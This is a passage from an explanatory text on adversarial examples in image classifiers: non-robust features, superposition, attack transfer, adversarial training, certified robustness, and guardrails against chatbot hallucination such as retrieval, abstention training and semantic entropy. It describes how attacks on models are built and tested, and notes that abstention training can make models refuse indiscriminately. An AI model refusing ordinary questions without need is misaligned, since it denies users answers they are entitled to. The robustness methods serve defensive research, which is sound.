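It remains unclear what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and not strange artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), the 2023 paper concludes that they help only when networks learn from labels. That narrower claim still covers ordinary image classifiers, which learn from labels. *Natural Jammers* also identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features can mislead a network even without an attacker. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) finds that non-robust features are useful for classifying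 medical images too.

### Three features in two dimensions

None of this describes how a network represents its features internally. Many researchers assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity. If feature i has direction vᵢ, of length 1, and is present with strength aᵢ, the activity is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. The network reads off feature j as

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over i ≠ j.

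The sum is interference from the other features. It is zero when all the directions are at right angles, but a layer with two dimensions can hold only two such directions. A third feature's direction has to overlap with at least one of the others, an arrangement called superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give an example with v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.71, −0.71). Suppose that the network should name the strongest feature, and an attacker adds 0.2 of feature 3:

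| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strength before | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Network's reading before | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.14 |
| True strength after | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Network's reading after | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

Feature 2 is still the strongest, but the network's output is now feature 1, even though the attacker changed neither. If v₃ were (0.71, 0.71), the same push would raise the readings of features 1 and 2 equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged. The damage therefore depends on the angles between features as well as their number.

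In this setting, the most effective attack from class s to class t changes each input i in proportion to vᵢ · (vₜ − vₛ). For the attack in the table, from feature 2 to feature 1, this product is 1 for feature 1, −1 for feature 2 and 1.41 for feature 3, so the most effective attack changes feature 3 the most, even though that feature seems irrelevant.

The benefits of superposition normally outweigh the interference it causes, because any one image contains only a few of the features that a network represents, so only a few interfere at once. But an attacker can activate many features together, and the small amounts of interference from each add up, as in the linear argument.

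### Toy networks with adjustable superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each feature is rarer in the data. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying the share of inputs in which each feature appeared from 100% to 10%, and attacked each network with changes of 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

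Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. An ordinary network they examined had about twice as much interference as a robust one. In these toy models, then, superposition and robustness affect each other. One weakness is that making features rarer also changes the data, though they argue that this should make the networks look less vulnerable, not more.

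Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of dimensions in the hidden layer. Each input number counted as evidence for one class, and the right answer was the class with the most total evidence, so they could recalculate it after every attack. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the right one. With five dimensions, robust accuracy was 87% for 10 classes and 34% for 20. The attacks that gradient descent found closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0.

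*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects these results to non-robust features. Elimadi used Gorton and Lewis's toy model but made 30 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training discarded all 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones at all four levels of rarity tested. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. With fewer features to store, the adversarially trained network needed less superposition. But the experiment's design made this outcome likely, because the attack budget was around 1, several times the largest value a weak feature could take.

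### Evidence from image classifiers

The evidence that superposition causes vulnerability is much weaker in full-sized networks. Nobody has a list of the features in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to estimate superposition indirectly. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of ResNet18 image classifiers more accurately when the classifiers were more robust, which suggests that the more robust classifiers had less superposition. But adversarial training changes many things at once, and anything that simplified the activity might also make it easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no such alternative explanation, but they have no way to alter superposition in a real network and test whether robustness changes too.

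They also found that an image attacked by projected gradient descent activated about 351 autoencoder features in the last stage, compared with 126 for a clean image. We would expect this increase if attacks work through interference. But an image attacked by the fast gradient sign method, which also fools networks, activated only 128.

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which are transformers for images, with a narrow layer before the output. They used the angles between the directions for the classes to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the remaining classes. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. In models without a narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 and the number of dimensions in use fell from 29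 to 6 as they strengthened weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

These correlations concern the form of the attacks, not how often they succeed. The correlation of 0.14 means that interference between classes accounts for about 2% of the variation, so it explains little about the form of attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with light regularisation. Interference may matter more in networks that distinguish many classes, such as ResNet18, which has 512 dimensions in its last hidden layer for 1,000 ImageNet classes. The analysis also leaves out interference in earlier layers.

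### Why attacks transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues observed that attacks can transfer between networks. This transfer is a useful test of the rival explanations because it requires two networks to have the same weakness.

| Explanation | Implication for transfer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional geometry | Every network has errors close to most inputs, but not necessarily the same errors | Does not predict transfer without a further assumption |
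| Bugs in one network | Attacks should not transfer | Nakkiran's attacks transferred 0.8% of the time |
| Non-robust features | Attacks transfer between networks that learn the same patterns | Five architectures that Ilyas and colleagues compared |
| Superposition | Attacks transfer between networks with similar angles between features | Toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues |

The best evidence on transfer in realistic networks comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who trained five architectures on next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on real photographs after this training, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 transferred to normally trained networks of that architecture. Nakkiran's attacks fit the low end of the same trend, since they don't transfer and networks trained on them don't learn to classify real photographs.

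The superposition account adds a mechanism for why attacks transfer between networks. In toy models, features that often occur together tend to settle at angles that limit their interference. When inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. Transfer rose to 33% when the data linked inputs in pairs and to 98% when correlations linked all the classes. Stevinson and colleagues prove that rotating all the feature directions together leaves the best attack on the input unchanged, so the directions need not match for an attack to transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) makes the related point that attacks on inputs transfer between networks that compute the same function, whereas changes to their internal activity usually do not.

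*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that attacks transfer better among adversarially trained classifiers than among ordinary ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also finds that attacks made on adversarially trained networks transfer unusually well, and attributes this to the networks' reliance on more general, meaningful features. These results are hard to explain if shared non-robust features are the only reason for transfer, because adversarial training should then reduce transfer by removing those features. Two networks can apparently share a weakness through any features they have in common, whether or not people can see them.

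### Which explanations can both be true

Non-robust features are patterns in the data, while superposition is a way of storing patterns, so the two explanations are compatible. Either can also make a network vulnerable without the other. The two-number classifier fails under attack even though it stores each number in a separate dimension, without superposition. The networks of Stevinson and colleagues fail even though every input plainly counts towards one class. The two causes may also interact, because a pattern can be robust when its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the class and brittle when it overlaps with them. Bugs can exist alongside both causes.

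The explanations differ on the main cause of adversarial examples in real networks. Gorton and Lewis suspect that it may be superposition. The most direct test would be to reduce superposition in a full-sized classifier without changing its training images or its accuracy, and then attack it. Robust accuracy should rise sharply if superposition is the main cause, and hardly at all if non-robust features are. Until someone finds a way to do this, an easier check would be to train an ordinary network on the stripped images and estimate its superposition. If it were more robust than a network trained on the original images but had as much superposition, that would be evidence against superposition as the main cause.

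Existing comparisons of ordinary and robust networks cannot show which explanation is correct, because each explanation predicts a correlation that researchers have found. Adversarial training removes non-robust features, reduces superposition in toy models and probably in real networks, and is associated with the lower-dimensional class regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured.

This is one reason why Gorton and Lewis report no consensus on the fundamental mechanism and Salvatore and colleagues still called the origins of adversarial examples mysterious in 2026. Researchers also use the word "feature" differently. Ilyas and colleagues mean a function of the image, while Gorton and Lewis mean a direction in a layer. The attack method also affects which cause researchers find, since projected gradient descent mostly exploits shared features, while Nakkiran's method deliberately avoids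 them. Stevinson and colleagues expect the mechanism to vary with the attack and the network, so that no single explanation will cover every adversarial example.

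## Training for robustness and proving it

Engineers can train a network to resist adversarial examples without settling why those examples exist. Adversarial training, which Ilyas and colleagues used to filter non-robust features out of photographs, produces the most robust image classifiers, but the evidence for their robustness comes only from testing. A certificate is a proof that no change to an input, up to a stated size, can alter the network's answer. So far, networks with certificates are less accurate than adversarially trained ones or withstand only smaller changes.

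### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss low. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep it low after an attacker has changed every input:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use this loop on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255:

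1. Start from a random change δ within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and move each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Update the weights by gradient descent on the attacked image, with its correct label.

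Eight steps of 2/255 can move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other, so ten are enough to reach any combination of extremes. The loop makes each training step take about nine times as much computation.

In the earlier example of two-number images, the linear classifier that does best under attack weights the brittle second number only about 0.6 times as much as the first, instead of 40 times as much. Robust accuracy rises from 9% to 80%, while ordinary accuracy falls from 99% to 85%.

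The loop finds a damaging change, but it may not be the worst one. The main evidence that it comes close, as Durgule (2026) recounts in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, is that attacks from many random starting points reach similar losses. Shortening the loop saves money but is risky. A network trained against a single gradient step may learn to resist that step and suddenly lose its robustness to longer attacks. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, it avoided collapse in all four runs on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of about 50%.

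### Robust accuracy on the standard tests

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks. Its best CIFAR-10 network comes from Bartoldson and colleagues. Wang, Li and colleagues seem to have the best published result for ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, they trained a billion-parameter network on more than a billion captioned images from the web. Both records date from 2024 and appear to be unbeaten as of late 2026.

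| Network | Test and ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The ImageNet budget is half as large, so the two records are not comparable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best ordinary accuracies, with no robustness required, as 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 network therefore makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the most accurate one.

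Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that people would give the original label to about 90% of all the attacked images. In the other 10% or so, the attack had changed the picture enough that the label no longer fit. By that standard, the network is about 16 points behind people, though it is 26 points short of a perfect score. The 90% does not measure people's robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network, not people.

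This result also qualifies the usual claim that adversarial examples do not fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite other experiments in which small changes to high-resolution photographs fooled people, especially changes designed to fool a robust network. An attack on a robust network apparently has to alter features that people use too.

More computing power will not close the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters and fitted their losses with

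L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, whereas their record network took a little over 10²¹. Wang and colleagues saw no levelling off on ImageNet, but their largest run used only about 12 times the computing of the previous best.

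### Adaptive testing

In the years after the panda example, researchers published many defences that stopped existing attacks, but a large number failed as soon as someone designed an attack for that particular defence. Often the defence had only hidden the gradient. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow, even though misclassified pictures are still as close to the original as before. An attacker can get round this by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing.

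This history made adaptive testing the standard. Testers assume that the attacker knows the defence, and they design their attack to get round it. A robust accuracy figure is more credible the harder testers have tried to lower it. Measurements taken during an attack, such as how the loss rises, are a poor substitute for that effort. Durgule found that the average loss rose similarly during attacks on two small networks with quite different robust accuracies.

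The RobustBench leaderboard tests networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. The *RobustBench* paper reports that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures it was used to check. Even on networks with real robustness, it finds errors that a long gradient attack misses. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet network had 52.2% accuracy under 100 steps of projected gradient descent and 49.7% under AutoAttack.

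A defence can be tuned to beat a fixed set of attacks, so the leaderboard also accepts attacks designed for individual entries. One entry added an extra operation to the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues and seemed to raise its robust accuracy to 75.28%. An attack that worked round the operation cut the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network.

### Randomised smoothing

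A failed attack does not rule out a better one, but a certificate does. Randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the exact guarantee in 2019, provides certificates for any classifier f, however large. To classify an image x, a program does the following:

1. Make many copies of x, adding independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
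2. Run f on each copy.
3. Answer with the commonest label.

The procedure is a new classifier, g. Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the commonest label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

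R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The votes change fastest when a flat boundary separates the copies with the most common label from the rest. Even then, a change of length r can lower pA only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). In the example, a change of length 1 leaves at least 63% of the votes for the original label and at most 37% for the runner-up. At length 1.16, the two labels could tie. The same property of normal distributions that makes most inputs lie close to a boundary in high dimensions also limits how quickly an attacker can shift the vote.

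In practice the program has to estimate pA from a sample. If all of 10,000 copies get the same label, it can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that pA is at least 0.9993. This limits R to about 3.2σ, however stable the network really is. More noise therefore allows a larger radius, but it also obscures the picture. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives these approximate shares of handwritten digits for which plain smoothing is both correct and certified:

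| Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96.6% | 85.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 90.2% | 70.6% | 23.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 77.0% | 62.4% | 42.8% | 18.6% | 5.6% |

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy copies of an input, so engineers often remove the noise first. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, do this so well that off-the-shelf models give some of the best results.

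### What the certificate covers

The guarantee covers g, the vote, and does not make f more robust. It applies to one image at a time and ensures only that g's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. Because it relies on sampling, it holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Running g also takes a lot of computation, since each answer requires thousands of runs of f.

It is also tied to the ℓ2 distance. An ℓ2 radius of 1.16 covers any change of up to 5 brightness steps in every value of a CIFAR-10 picture. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the same radius does not cover even a one-step change in every value, because changes to more values add up to a greater distance. Larger pictures stay recognisable under more noise, which partly offsets this. Rotating the picture slightly can exceed the radius even though it looks the same to a person. A printed sticker or a pair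 of patterned spectacles can also exceed it, and Bastounis and colleagues list both among attacks that have worked on real systems.

### Certificates from inside the network

Other certificates use the network's structure and need no random votes. The simplest method replaces each pixel value with the interval of values it could take under attack and passes the intervals through the layers. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score of the right class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within those pixel intervals can succeed.

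The intervals grow too wide. If a value a lies in an interval of width 0.2, a unit that subtracts a from itself always outputs 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width builds up over many layers. Engineers therefore train networks to keep the intervals narrow, which restricts what the networks can learn.

Another method limits the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can stretch the distance between two inputs. Bastounis and colleagues derive an upper limit on it by multiplying the largest stretch factors of all the layers. If each of seven layers can at most double a distance, the limit is 128, which is usually far above the true value. Designing each layer so that it never increases distances keeps the limit from growing as layers are added.

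*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which a verifier proves robustness within the budget. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. For a small network from 2020 on RobustBench, the two are close. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the unquestioned state of the art at this budget. SortNet, a Lipschitz-based network from 2022, reached a certified accuracy of about 40% and an accuracy of about 55% on unaltered images.

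The best network scores 73.71% in tests at this budget, while the highest proven accuracy is around 40%, for a different and much less accurate network. Some of the gap may be errors that nobody has found, and some is due to the looseness of the proofs. On ImageNet, the certified and tested accuracies are both 71%, but they apply to changes of very different sizes. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model in 2023 to certify that accuracy for changes of ℓ2 length up to 0.5, while Wang and colleagues tested at a budget of 4/255 per value, which allows lengths of up to about 6.1.

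### More data

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers, and each number is the label, +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. Multiplying a single training example by its label and using the result as the weights gives a classifier that is more than 99.9% accurate, because it combines 10,000 weak clues. But the weights also contain that example's noise. An attacker who knows the weights and may change each number by up to 0.5 can lower the average score for the right class from 10,000 to about −10,000, which makes nearly every answer wrong. Averaging ten examples cancels enough of the noise to raise robust accuracy above 99%.

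Schmidt and colleagues showed that every training method needs this extra training data. In their version, the noise grows with the number of dimensions d, but slowly enough that one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows almost as fast as √d.

Practice fits the theory well. The record CIFAR-10 network trained on 300 million synthetic pictures, 6,000 times as many as in the original training set. When Wang and colleagues replaced the ImageNet training set with one about ten times larger but kept the training time the same, robust accuracy rose by 1.4 points and ordinary accuracy by 1.0.

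### Lower accuracy on ordinary inputs

In 2019 Tsipras and colleagues constructed data on which robustness and accuracy conflict even with unlimited examples. Each input has one strong feature that matches the label with probability p and a great many weak features that together identify it almost perfectly. The attacker can shift each weak feature just far enough to make it look like the other class, but cannot change the strong one. The attacked input then looks like a natural input from the other class on which the strong feature happens to be wrong. An accurate classifier has learned to trust the weak features in that situation, so it gives the wrong answer. A classifier with an ordinary error rate of at most e has

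robust accuracy ≤ e × p/(1 − p).

If p is 95%, a classifier that is right 99% of the time has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has at most 1.9%.

Real networks lose accuracy when trained for robustness. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found average losses of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255, and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures like CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes.

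It is less clear that such a loss is unavoidable for photographs. The theorem depends on highly predictive features that an attacker can completely reverse, and other data, such as the concentric spheres, allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. When Wang and colleagues went from a small model trained on ImageNet to a much larger one trained on web images, ordinary accuracy rose from 73.0% to 83.3% and accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 52.5% to 68.2%. At least part of the loss therefore seems to come from limited data and network size.

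### More parameters and robust overfitting

Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a network needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all. If a network with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, its Lipschitz constant is, leaving out constant factors, at least

√(nd/p).

Keeping this near 1 takes about nd parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of values in each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so it would take about 154 million parameters, about 1,500 times as many as Zhang and colleagues needed to memorise the labels.

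The theorem sets a minimum size, but a network that meets it may still not be robust. It also assumes that the data spread out in all d dimensions. If photographs vary in only about 20 directions, nd falls to a million, which even the small Inception network exceeds. The theorem therefore gives a plausible reason why size helps robustness, but it can't reliably predict how large a robust network must be.

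Adversarial training also lacks the benign overfitting of ordinary training. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that if adversarial training runs long enough, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while robust accuracy on new images gets worse. This is called robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it happens gradually and even when training uses strong attacks. Stopping early prevents much of the damage. A large supply of new images also helps, because a network that sees each image only once has little opportunity to memorise it.

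### Why the proofs do not carry over to language

Every certificate described here covers a precisely defined set of inputs, and it is useful only if all of them should get the same answer. For images, a small limit on pixel changes meets this condition fairly well, though the study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that it fails for about 10% of attacked images at a limit of 8/255. For text, nobody has found a distance measure that meets it even roughly.

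The mathematics itself can handle text. For example, a classifier can read a 100-word message by voting over random selections of 10 words. An attacker who replaces three words affects only the roughly 27% of selections that include at least one of them, so a label with more than 77.4% of the votes will keep its majority. The proof is valid, but replacing a single word can reverse the message's meaning, and the proof does not cover a complete rewording.

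Restricting the changes to synonyms deals with the first problem but not the second. A sentence with five interchangeable words in each of 20 positions has about 95 trillion versions, and a proof covering all of them would still not cover a change in word order. Another option is to measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network represents text. But the region within a fixed distance of an embedding contains many points that correspond to no text, and two sentences with opposite meanings can lie close together. The distance also comes from a trained network, which an attacker may be able to fool.

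Robustness is also harder to certify for a chatbot than for a classifier. A classifier returns a label, so "the same answer" has an exact meaning, but a chatbot can refuse a request or comply with it in thousands of different wordings. A certificate would need a rule for telling refusals from compliance, and in practice that rule is usually another trained classifier.

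## Safeguards against false statements

Nobody can yet certify that a chatbot's answers are true, so developers rely on guardrails. Explanations of hallucination suggest two of them. Software can look up facts that the model lacks, and further training can teach the model to abstain where earlier training taught it to guess. Other safeguards only try to catch false answers before anyone uses them, so they don't require a theory of why the model errs.

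### Looking facts up

In retrieval-augmented generation, software uses the question to search a collection of documents and puts the best-matching passages into the prompt. The model then writes an answer from them, usually with citations. Guo and Li point out that this lifts the memory limit. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for short biographies of 198 little-known people, with each person's Wikipedia page in the prompt. A model with 4 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

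That experiment gave the model the right page, but real software has to find it, which is especially hard in law. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hallucination-Free?* that the answer to a legal question may be spread over many court opinions, and that a passage with the right words may come from the wrong jurisdiction or decade. In 2024 they put more than 200 questions to commercial research tools. One of the tools' makers had said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's tool, compared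 with 43% for GPT-4 without the legal databases. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to over 60% of the questions.

These figures are now out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the study seems to have tested older versions of the products. But newer models also make errors with retrieval, as Gemini 3 Pro did on the FACTS test with search. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) reports that when open models received only the top-ranked passage, Gemma-3-4B gave 71 unsupported answers out of 100 on one dataset, and Qwen2.5-14B gave 93 on another. Both models are small and these are two of the worst cases, so the results show how badly models can do with so little retrieved text but don't measure how often that happens. Adding passages does not always help, because some distract the model.

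A second program can check whether each citation supports the text by scoring how strongly the cited passage implies the claim. Chen and colleagues found that a checker with 184 million parameters did at least as well as a language model asked to rate each claim. They report that the checker used over 100 times less computation. Their figures for equal amounts of text give a factor of about 29, so the rest of the difference probably comes from having the language model score every claim five times.

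Two errors from the legal study show what such a check can and cannot catch. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, so a checker would have found no passage to support the claim. Lexis+ AI applied the abortion-law standard from the *Casey* decision, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. *Casey* does set out that standard, so a checker comparing the claim with the opinion would have passed it.

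Retrieval requires an extra search and a longer prompt. Adding five 400-token passages to a 50-token question makes a 2,050-token prompt, and the developer pays for every token. The checker adds little to the cost, but it rejects some true claims because the retrieved passages don't cover them.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can train a model to abstain by asking it many questions with known answers, recording which ones it gets right, and fine-tuning it to answer those and reply "I don't know" to the others. They can also use reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers, similar to what Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. Either way, the model learns to decline by itself, with no extra computation per question.

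The results of Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that the effect can be large, but those of gpt-5-thinking-mini suggest that it can come with many more refusals. Teaching a model when to decline is also hard. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, warn that such training can make a model refuse indiscriminately, and that what it learns transfers poorly to new kinds of question because few benchmarks reward abstention. Fine-tuning on new facts can also cause problems. In an experiment that Kalai and colleagues cite, it reduced hallucination at first but increased it later.

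A developer can also tell the model to abstain when it lacks evidence. In a 50-question test for *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered none of the questions they should have declined when given this instruction. With so few questions, the true rate of such answers could still be as high as about 6%. The models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

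### Asking the same question ten times

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the fact that confabulated answers change from one attempt to the next. It takes a question and returns a number that is high when the answers disagree in meaning:

1. Sample ten answers from the model, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A language model judges this.
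3. Find the share p of the ten answers that falls in each group.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, over the groups.

This simpler version works with any chatbot. The full version, which weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them, performs about equally well.

Suppose that a model gives ten dates for a stranger's birthday, and 3 July appears four times, 15 June three times, 1 January twice and 9 October once. The semantic entropy is

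−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28.

The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten differ. Here is the same calculation for two other questions:

| Question | Ten answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital is Paris" (3) | 1.09 | 0 |
| A stranger's birthday | Four different dates (4, 3, 2, 1) | 1.28 | 1.28 |
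| City of the Eiffel Tower | "Dubai" (10) | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows that without the grouping, the correct answers about Paris look almost as uncertain as the invented birthdays. If the software declines to answer whenever the semantic entropy exceeds 0.7, it correctly names Paris, refuses to give a birthday, and wrongly says that the Eiffel Tower is in Dubai.

The method flags the birthday because the model doesn't favour any one date, so independent samples differ. It misses Dubai because the score measures only how much the samples agree. Less extreme cases can also hide errors. A model that gives the right answer 70% of the time and a single wrong one 30% of the time has a semantic entropy of about 0.61, as does one that repeats a misconception 70% of the time and gives the right answer 30% of the time.

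Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six open models of up to 70 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, which means it ranked the wrong answer above the right one in about one pair in five. Entropy over wordings averaged 0.691. The test counted every kind of error, including the consistent ones that the method cannot detect, so the method probably does better on confabulations alone.

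The grouping step also makes mistakes. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program counted these as different meanings and so flagged a correct answer. Longer texts need more work, because two biographies of one person may mention different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model split each biography into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to every question.

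The model therefore has to generate eleven answers to each question, including the one the user sees. Grouping the other ten means checking whether one answer implies another, which takes 18 checks if all ten agree and up to 90 if they all differ. The model can generate the samples at the same time, so the user's waiting time increases less than the developer's costs. Asking only twice, as Kalai and colleagues did with Gemini 3 Pro, is much cheaper but gives a cruder score.

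A detector can avoid sampling by using the probability that the model gave to its own answer. This takes almost no extra computation, but it can fail in the same cases as retrieval. In the two bad cases with a single retrieved passage, the signal weakened or even reversed, so that unsupported answers could receive higher probabilities than supported ones. Adding a second passage made the signal useful again.

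### Reading the model's internal activity

The known-entity features in Claude and Gemma suggest that a model's activity contains some information about whether it can recall a fact. A detector can use this information to estimate the chance that an answer is right from the activity values at the last layer. To train one, Farquhar and colleagues labelled several hundred of a model's answers as right or wrong and fitted a simple classifier to the activity behind them. Its AUROC was 0.687, well below that of semantic entropy, and fell further when the test questions came from a different dataset. This is a serious weakness, because a detector is most useful on questions that nobody anticipated.

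Xu and colleagues tried a more general measurement. Much of a transformer's factual knowledge seems to be stored in components called MLP blocks, which add their output to the activity at each layer. The researchers measure how much each block contributes, how far the activity changes direction from one layer to the next, and whether the block's update lines up with the activity's dominant direction. Changes in direction matter because they can change which possible next token ranks first, while scaling all the activity values up equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Xu and colleagues use these signals to adjust the model's confidence in its answer. Using this confidence to decide which questions to answer worked better than the other methods they tried, but an average of 25% of the answers given across six datasets were still wrong.

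Reading a model's activations adds almost no time or cost to an answer. The main expense is labelling training examples, which a developer may have to repeat for each new model. Customers who use a commercial model over the internet usually cannot see its activations, so this safeguard is available mainly to the company that runs the model.

### Conformal abstention

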